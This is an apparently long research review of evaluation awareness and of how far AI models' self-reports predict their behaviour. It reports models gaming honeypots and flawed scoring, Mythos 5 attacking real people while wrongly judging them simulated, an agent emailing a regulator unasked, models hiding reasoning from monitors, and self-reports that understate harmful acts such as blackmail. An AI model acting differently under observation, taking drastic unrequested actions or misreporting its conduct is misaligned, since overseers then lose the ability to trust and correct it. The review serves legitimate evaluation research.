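| Five times that rate (12.5%) | 12.1% |
| Every run | 96.1% |

The top and bottom rows are worst-case bounds, with suspicion in the role that blocking played in the agent's log.

The rate in real use also depends on how often the model suspects it is being tested. If it suspected a test in 20% of real cases and always behaved well in those, the estimate would fall from 2.5% to 2.0%. If it suspected a test as often in real use as it did in testing, and the situations were the same, the original 0.1% would be about right.

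### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

The 2.5% figure relies on the assumption that the model behaves well when it suspects a test. But a model can mention that it may be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway, or behave worse.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. In these long tasks, the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

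The gap was largest in the models that most often misdescribed the test's purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. For models like these, the test would overestimate misbehavior, and correcting the rate upward to 2.5% would increase the error. Part of the gap may exist because the test tasks were comparable to the real ones but not identical.

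A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The 34% may also underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it doesn't suspect a test, because it could have recognized the honeypot without the line.

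peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers one environment. However, Fable 5.2 also cheated close to 0% of the time in most of the other honeypots peralice tried, yet it cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. A developer with only the honeypot results would have thought the model much more honest than it was.

Anthropic has tried to measure directly whether awareness of being tested affects what a model does. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives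 neither the direction nor the size of the effect. This omission is serious because awareness could change behaviour in either direction, and the two cases call for opposite corrections. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a trap, or go along with it because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

Researchers can also change a model's awareness that it is being tested and re-run the task. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior. Of the methods here, this comes closest to observing the missing branch, although removing the awareness may also change other things about the run.

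Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

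Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that does harm because it thinks nothing is real can make that mistake with real people. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, since it may stop behaving well once the suspicion goes away.

### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

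Whether better tests can stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested depends on what causes the suspicion. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate cues in the task, such as an unusually sensitive request, from cues in the environment, such as a tool result that looks fake. They tested whether models working as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools, as in Lim and Neo's audits. To make the setting more convincing, they copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code.

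To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, summarized each task, and had Petri recreate it. The real and recreated sessions involved the same tasks, so a model could tell them apart only by the environment. When shown one of each and asked which was the test, most models did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Models found it much easier to tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, and often mentioned the high stakes when explaining their answers.

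Overlap seems to hold roughly for ordinary coding, but developers already have plenty of real coding sessions. Overlap fails for the sabotage scenarios, where developers have few or no real sessions. Souly and colleagues think suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable. They add that it does no harm if the same tasks are equally common in real use, since the model would be just as suspicious there.

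Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the early Opus 4.5 showed no confirmed sabotage. With reasoning turned on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. These models are well behind current models, so the near-chance results may not hold for a model like Mythos 5.2.

Petri can create a selection problem because the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else when the tested model's output expresses suspicion. Counting only the final branch then leaves out the branches the auditor abandoned for this reason. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for the final branch, for any branch and for the average over all branches.

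### Making the tests more realistic

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways to make Petri's audits harder to recognize. One is critique refinement, which spends more computing on each message or tool result that the auditor writes:

1. The auditor drafts its next action.
2. A copy of the model under test criticizes anything that looks like a test.
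3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the model under test picks the version that looks more like real use.

The full version refines each of four drafts twice, then compares the four winners. To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model a finished audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. An audit indistinguishable from a real conversation would be chosen half the time.

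| Model under test | Ordinary audits that won | Audits with critique refinement that won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside the software that real programmers use, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those in real use. In coding audits this raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but none of the other four models got above 3%. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. Even so, the stronger models recognized nearly all the audits when asked to compare them with real conversations. Lim and Neo's continuations of real coding sessions came much closer to real sessions, but Lim and Neo used a different judge and comparison.

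More realism also made the audits drift from their purpose. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticism took the audit's aim into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Much longer audits with many branches, using a similar amount of computing, found more worrying behavior but were less realistic. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch of each long audit won 18% of comparisons, while critique refinement won 28% on the same scenarios.

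Comparing behavior in the ordinary and the realistic audits does not isolate the effect of suspicion, because the scenarios also differed. That difference could have changed the results even for a model that never suspected a test. Misbehavior was higher in the realistic audits for three of the models and lower for GPT-5.5. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's misbehavior was largely drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator after finding documented wrongdoing with no person available to consult. The realistic audits never produced that situation. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work in the realistic audits, but had refused such requests in the ordinary audits, where the harm was obvious.

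A realistic test may still lack a cue that exists only in real use. In the discussion of *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, one commenter describes developers forgetting to test dates a year in the future. If a model's behavior depended on the date, it could pass every test and then behave differently next year. Comparing the tests with today's real conversations wouldn't reveal this, because those conversations don't contain next year's dates either.

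### Suspicion that a model doesn't voice

The illustration counted a run as free of suspicion if the model didn't mention any. Suppose the model silently suspected a test in half of those 400 runs. If it still always behaved well under suspicion, the 10 cases of misbehaviour all came from the other 200 runs, and the rate without suspicion is 5% instead of 2.5%.

Ahlqvist and colleagues treat voiced suspicion as a lower bound on awareness. They consider a model's ability to pick out the test when asked to be closer to an upper bound, since the model may not think about it unless asked. The two measures differ widely for GPT-5.5, which hardly ever voiced suspicion but ranked the real conversation as more realistic 99% of the time.

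Models can also do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without showing any working. AISI estimates that these problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the problems earlier models could solve this way. Considering whether a situation is a test presumably takes less thought. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show that models hide suspicion on their own. However, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

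A drop in how often models say they suspect a test is hard to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have mentioned its suspicions less often.

### What behavior in one setting can rule out in another

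Perhaps a developer could do without realistic tests by working out what the model is trying to achieve and predicting what it would do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far this could work for an agent that is about as orderly as anyone could ask. They make three assumptions:

- **An internal causal model.** The agent acts as if it had a set of equations describing how each thing depends on other things and on chance. The equations give an answer for any change to the world, including changes the agent has never met.
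- **Optimality.** The agent makes whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to that model, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Grounding.** In the setting where people have observed the agent, its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision.

The observer knows what followed each decision, including the utility, but can't see the internal model. Someone then changes the setting by fixing one of its variables.

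In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. So far, 40% of patients have had good blood pressure. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Previously, 40% of patients under treatment 1 had good blood pressure and a good outcome, compared with 20% under treatment 0. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond with good blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about them. It might expect treatment 1 to succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new cases, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%.

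The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit all the observations equally well. In one, the expected success rates are 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. In the other, they are 40% and 80%, so an agent with that model would make the opposite choice.

The theorem says exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest case, where the agent has no further information about the individual case, the lowest value the agent could expect from some alternative has to exceed the highest value it could expect from the decision. Let p be the share of past cases in which the new condition already held, and suppose it is the same for both decisions. Let a be the average utility of the alternative in those cases, and b the average utility of the decision. The requirement is

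p × a > p × b + (1 − p), or equivalently a − b > (1 − p)/p

| Share of past cases with the new condition (p) | Lead the alternative needs (a − b) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 (impossible) |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

Since utility runs from 0 to 1, the lead can't exceed 1, so the observer can rule anything out only if the new condition held in more than half of the past cases. If the requirement isn't met, there are always two internal models that fit the observations but differ on which decision is better.

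We can argue that the same result applies to testing. Suppose the new condition is that there is no sign of a test, and that this held in 4% of runs. The alternative would then need a lead of 24, so no amount of good behavior in those tests could rule out any action in real use. This is too pessimistic if the developer knows more than the theorem assumes. For example, a developer who removes the signs from a random 4% of runs knows that those runs are typical and can estimate the behavior directly from them, as long as removing the signs works.

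Real models may not be the consistent optimizers the theorem describes, so the theorem is less reassuring when it rules out an action. Ruling out an action means showing that the agent would consider another one better. But a language model picks its words partly at random, can misread a task, and may not pursue the same aim in every context, so it could still take the worse action in one run in a thousand. Mythos 5 carried out attacks in situations where it stated that they would harm real people. This looks like the same kind of inconsistency, although an agent that consistently gave little weight to that harm would also have attacked.

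The theorem's negative result is harder to avoid, because even perfectly consistent agents can match in every observation and then behave differently, and allowing less consistent agents only adds possibilities. Doing better requires an assumption that rules some of them out, such as that a model behaves similarly in similar situations. That may well be true of most models most of the time, but tests that a model can recognize are a poor way to check it. Bellot and colleagues see their result as a reason to study or design an agent's internal model directly.

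## Checking a model's own account of what it would have done

Studying an agent's internal model is difficult, but anyone can ask the agent what it would have done. After the file deletion, an investigator might ask, "Would you have deleted it without that instruction?" The reply is a self-report, a model's own statement about what it does, did or would have done. Self-reports are easy to get, even for branches that nobody can run, but they can mislead, as Kimi K2.5's explanations of its email warnings did. Investigators can find out how far to trust self-reports by testing them on branches that they can run.

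### How to test a self-report

1. Describe several situations to the model and ask how often it would take the action in each. Record the answers before running anything.
2. Put the model in each situation many times, in separate conversations, and measure how often it takes the action.
3. Compare the predicted rates with the actual ones. Check whether the predictions rank the situations correctly, and whether they are too high or too low overall.
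4. Score some predictions that never consult the model, such as the rates at which other models take the action.

The self-report and the behavior should come from separate conversations because asking for a self-report can change the behavior. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, found that models gave some different answers when they also had to account for them.

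Suppose the investigator tests the file-deleting agent in four situations and gets these invented results:

| Situation | Agent's prediction | Agent's actual rate | Other agents' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Without the instruction | 10% | 40% | 45% |
| File still in use | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Rule against deleting files | 0% | 5% | 10% |

The agent's predictions correlate with its actual rates at above 0.99, but they are 25 percentage points too low on average. The other agents' rates correlate with the agent's actual rates at 0.97 and are only about one point too low on average. The agent's answers indicated which situations were risky, but an investigator could have ranked the situations equally well using only the other agents' rates.

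### Why agreement is not self-knowledge

A model can describe itself correctly using information available to anyone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan in which a model wrote a sentence and then had to identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The model could do this, but a different model did just as well from the prompt and the sentence. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. It seems to have judged the text as any reader would, with no sign of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same records lacks.

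High raw agreement is also easy to achieve when the behavior is rare. If an agent deletes files in 2% of cases and always says it wouldn't, its answers match its behavior 98% of the time, but they are no more useful than those of the classifier that calls every command harmless.

### What models know about themselves in particular

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the full test on nine evaluations. These covered discrimination, sycophancy, exam accuracy, cheating for points, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, two aspects of how an airline's customer-service agent handles forbidden requests, and extreme acts such as blackmail. Six of the twelve model entries were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off.

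Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a condition is an exam subject, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user disagrees. Blandfort and Pawar correlated predicted and actual rates across the conditions, then averaged the correlations over models and evaluations. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

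| Information available | Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Another model, about this one | 0.28 |
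| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | Their average, with no question asked | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behavior better when they had more information, but asking about the model itself never worked better than asking about agents in general. With the exact items, the two kinds of question produced about equally good predictions (the 95% interval for the difference was −0.10 to 0.03).

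Averaging several models' answers removes noise that a single model's answers contain, which makes the 0.35 less striking. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior. If the answers depended on self-knowledge, the first correlation should be clearly higher than the second.

Measurement noise doesn't explain the weak results. Each actual rate comes from a limited number of runs, so even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest reachable correlation, called the noise ceiling, by simulating repeated measurements from each set of rates and taking the square root of the agreement between them. They left out cases with a ceiling below about 0.71. In the median remaining case, self-predictions from the exact items reached 27%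 of the ceiling, while predictions from other models' behavior reached 69%.

A model also can't show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to one model as

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. It was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, so a poor result there means little.

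The share was about 97% for the airline agent's policy violations. Other models' behavior did not help predict these violations (−0.09), so accurate self-predictions could have stood out. Self-predictions from the exact items reached only 0.11. But that evaluation had only seven test conditions, and the models were given only the opening of a long interaction. A model might predict its own general tendencies correctly and still fail to predict how such a conversation would develop.

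The best evidence that models have some self-knowledge is that their self-predictions from the exact items still helped a little in predicting their behavior after the researchers accounted for other models' behavior (partial correlation 0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20). But a model could also produce this result by noticing something in the items that affects many models but is missed by the average of this particular group. In the development data, models seemed to predict themselves better than others on two evaluations, by 0.21 and 0.17, but on the final test data those advantages were −0.11 and 0.03.

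Larger models did not do detectably better. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the correlation for self-reports was 0.02 higher for the three frontier models than for smaller models. The interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a real improvement is still possible.

### Understating harmful behavior

Self-reports also tend to be flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they could see the exact items, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves above agents in general.

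Clearer questions could make a model's predictions about its own behavior less accurate. In development tests, a Gemini model predicted that it would choose the highest-scoring option over the one it believed was correct 75% of the time, on average. When the researchers explicitly described this as picking a wrong answer for points, its average prediction fell to 0%. In the evaluation that includes blackmail, models mostly predicted rates near 0% when shown the whole scenario, although the actual rate reached 85% in some conditions.

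Asking the model about agents in general removes much of this bias on average, but doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. Given only a description, the model's predictions about itself missed the actual rate by 25 points on average, and its predictions about agents in general missed by 27. On cheating for points, its self-reports were 2 points too low, while its predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high. An investigator therefore can't correct a particular self-report by adding 15 points.

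Some denials may be accurate. The low correlations show that models are poor at telling which situations are risky for them, not that every denial is false. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave out nine combinations of model and evaluation because the behavior never occurred, which left nothing to correlate. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, never did anything harmful in the blackmail evaluation, which had 24 conditions with 20 runs each. For either model, "I would not" fits all 480 runs, and the average rate of harmful behavior in those conditions is probably below about 0.6%. However, the researchers could not check whether these models had recognized the test.

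Blandfort and Pawar advise against treating a model's "I would not" as reassurance. If the model can't be measured directly, they suggest using a similar model's measured behavior or asking about AI agents in general. The airline result is a reason for caution about the first option, because similar models are a good guide only to behavior that models share.

### Asking a model to disregard what it knows

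Many counterfactual claims are about what a model would have done without some piece of information, such as "The model would have answered the same without the hint." A model that has already read the hint has to work out what it would have said without it. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this with information about race and gender in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

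The researchers wrote 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a blinded version that left out both and referred to the person as "they". A model's answer to the blinded version is the true counterfactual, so the researchers could check whether the model could reproduce that answer when given a version that included gender and race.

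They measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", in units called logits. Adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This table gives the average distance from the blinded answer:

| Instruction added to the full version | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
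| Consider only a redacted version, shown in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Asking directly for the counterfactual had the largest effect. It quadrupled Qwen's error and more than doubled GPT-4.1's, from 3.85 logits (a factor of about 47 in the odds) to 9.24 (a factor of about 10,000).

These factors overstate the practical effect when a model is already confident. Going from a 99.9% chance of "yes" to 99.998% adds about 3.9 logits but changes almost no decisions. Still, asking the model to decide without knowing made "yes" much more likely, especially in scenarios where the blinded model would have said no, so at least some of the errors probably mattered.

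The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups. With the redacted version, neither race nor gender had a significant effect, but the answers were far from the blinded ones. A model can treat groups equally by shifting its answers for everyone, so equal treatment is no evidence that the model is answering as it would have without the information.

The test covered only two models, both well behind current ones. They gave one-word answers without reasoning first. A current model that can think at length might do better, so we would need a new test before applying these error sizes to it.

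### Letting the model ask a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor address this by replacing the model's guess with a re-run. They gave each model a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the model and returns the answer. To find out what it would have decided without knowing an applicant's race, the model submits a version of the case that omits it. The copy is never told the applicant's race, so that information can't influence its answer.

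The models often failed to use the tool. When asked to decide as if they did not know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 called it in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. Some calls were also badly prepared. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% of these calls, and Qwen left them in 65%. Sometimes the model sent the facts of the case without the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

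The researchers therefore also gave the models the answer to a correctly redacted prompt. Both models then mostly adopted this blinded answer. Their answers were closer to it than when they had no instruction, and they no longer significantly favored any group.

The remedy worked less well for sycophancy. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, and presented both sides, varying which one was the user's. The blinded copy received the same two accounts under neutral labels. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favored the user and 76% when it didn't. They conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The gap shows that knowing which side was the user's still affected the answer, but it is harder to establish from these counts that the models were knowingly sycophantic.

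An investigator can redact the prompt, check that no clues remain and run the model on it, without needing the model to call the tool. This tests the claim about the hint far better than asking the model does, although it can be hard to remove every trace of an instruction from an agent's long transcript.

### Explanations that help an observer predict

A model's explanation of what it did can also imply what it would have done in other branches. If an agent says it deleted a file because the disk was full, we would expect it to keep the file if the disk had free space. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to changed inputs.

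Early work checked models' accounts of their own behavior in two ways. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) tested whether models could identify what they would write in response to another prompt. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) examined what people could infer from a model's explanation and how often those inferences matched the model's behavior.

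An observer might predict well without any explanation, so later studies have the observer predict twice. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), slightly simplified, the two predictions are

first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

P is the observer, x the original input, y the model's answer to it, x′ the changed input and e the explanation. Any improvement from the first prediction to the second comes from the explanation.

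Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of what was possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, because it removes 30% of the errors.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most pairs came from real data on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Five models, including some of the 18, served as observers. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with normalized gains between 11% and 37%. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because models sometimes answer the same question differently.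 An observer who always knew one Qwen model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 78%, compared with 36% with the model's explanations.

The averages include some bad failures. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

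Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation produced a larger normalized gain in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They read this as a sign of privileged access, and it does suggest that the explanations contain something specific to the model. But the substitute came from a model that had not studied the original model's behavior, and an outside model with more information can do better. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model trained on records of another model's behavior predicted that behavior as well as the other model itself could after the same training.

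The size of the benefit also depends on the observer and on the changed inputs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict older models' answers to altered yes-or-no questions. The older models' explanations helped both groups. They raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted better without them.

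On one kind of question, the weaker observer's accuracy without explanations was only 40.5%, worse than guessing. Observers could decline to answer if they thought the information was insufficient, so the explanations may have improved accuracy partly by making observers more willing to guess, which would make the explanations look more informative than they are.

### Where the decision would flip

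A harder test is to ask the model for a change that would have led to a different answer. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have changed the prediction, and the model says it would have predicted low risk at 110. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, judge such statements on two criteria. A statement is valid if the prediction changes when the model sees the new case in a fresh conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would have been enough.

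The researchers built three small datasets containing every possible combination of a few features, such as age and education. They ran seven older models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, on every combination, so they knew exactly where each model's decision changed.

When the researchers didn't ask for a small change, the models' statements were usually valid but uninformative. For example, when asked what would make it value a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of valid statements fell from an average of 97% to 36%. No model found an exact minimal change in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

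Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of these failures. Unstable predictions weren't the main cause, since 91% of one model's invalid statements remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. Trouble with arithmetic wasn't the main cause either, because the reasoning models were nearly perfect at picking the closest of several cases. In 30 samples of its reasoning, one DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own response and wrote as if some other system would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own response raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

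In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) also found that models often made predictions that disagreed with their own counterfactual explanations.

### How both results can hold

An explanation can identify which factor matters without showing how much it would have to change to alter the answer. Suppose a model predicts heart disease whenever blood pressure is above 128, and explains its prediction for a patient at 135 by citing high blood pressure. An observer can then predict its answers at 110 and 160. But if asked for the smallest change that would alter its prediction, the model might propose lowering the pressure to 132, which is still above the threshold. Predicting the model's answers is easy in many cases, but finding the smallest change requires locating the threshold exactly.

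The tests also differ in who makes the prediction and how much it covers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues have an observer make the prediction after seeing the model's answer to a very similar case, so the model only has to say something useful about a decision it has just made. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues require the model to predict its own behavior, and Blandfort and Pawar require it to do so for whole groups of situations. A model might be able to say which detail influenced one answer without knowing how often it would give in to users across a whole subject.

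The agent's explanation of why it deleted the file is most useful for choosing which branch to run. If the agent says it deleted the file because the disk was full, the investigator can re-run the task with free space. A more exact statement, such as "I would have kept any file changed in the last eight days," deserves less trust, and the investigator should test it with files changed seven and nine days ago.

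### Predicting the effect of missing evidence

Sometimes the other branch contains information the model has never seen. Javadov and colleagues studied this with ten models that can read both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They withheld one of two inputs, such as a film's poster or its plot summary. They asked the model what its answer was, what it would answer with both inputs, and whether the input it had was sufficient. Then they supplied the missing input.

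| Task | Answers the model predicted would change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a film's genres from its plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Classifying a mathematical function shown as text and as an image | 0% | 7.4% |
| Finding the maximum flow through a network shown as text and as an image | 0% | 34.4% |
| Answering driving questions from two sets of camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

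These figures are medians across models and missing inputs. In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, more answers changed than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers asked. They had the model name the answer it would give rather than estimate the chance that its answer would change. Someone who hasn't seen a poster may have no better guess than their current answer, even if they think the poster will probably change it. The researchers also told the model that repeating its current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When they removed that remark for two of the models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, which was still far too low.

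Asking a model whether it has enough information avoids the first problem, because the model can say it needs more without guessing what the missing input contains. On the film task, models said this in a median of only 11.6% of cases. When they did, the answer then changed 77.6% of the time. But they had given this warning for only 13.9% of the answers that changed. It is therefore worth acting on a model's warning that it needs more information, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the information wouldn't matter.

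In the second and third tasks, the text and image contained the same information, so it was reasonable to predict that a model's answers wouldn't change. They changed anyway because the model couldn't read both forms equally well. A correct prediction had to account for the model's reading errors as well as the problem itself.

Models made similar mistakes about inputs they had already seen. After getting both the plot summary and the poster, they implied in 77% of cases that the summary alone would have given the same genres. When the researchers ran the summary alone, the genres were the same in only 45%. The implied claim is very similar to a model's claim that it would have given the same answer without a hint.

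## Training models to predict themselves, and answers nobody can check

Models that haven't been trained to predict what they would have done on another branch do it poorly. But when someone can run that branch, the result gives the correct answer, and developers can train models on thousands of such answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues at Anthropic do this in *Would this change your answer?* with CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behavior in a model's responses and edits the prompts to find the causes.

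### How CHIVE settles a claim

1. The model under study responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing that behavior, which stays fixed from then on.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses to each version. Another model applies the fixed question to every response.
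4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and CHIVE drops the weaker investigations.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), whose parameter names are misleading. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma got the range wrong in 1 of 30.

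Each claim in the resulting dataset says that a certain edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. They leave out everything in between. Applied to the edits in this investigation, the thresholds give:

| Edit | Responses with the wrong range | Claim that the edit matters |
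|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Left out |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | Left out |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

The gap between 15 and 50 points allows for sampling error, though not always enough. With 30 responses on each side and rates near one half, a measured change of 15 points has a 95% interval of about −10 to 40, so some claims labeled false may be true. The renaming result is much clearer, with a drop of 83 points and an interval of roughly 70 to 97.

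The investigator also writes an explanation, which in this case is that the names led Gemma to expect a range from min to max. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat these explanations as correct, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The labels depend only on the measured rates, so a mistaken investigator can't make them wrong.

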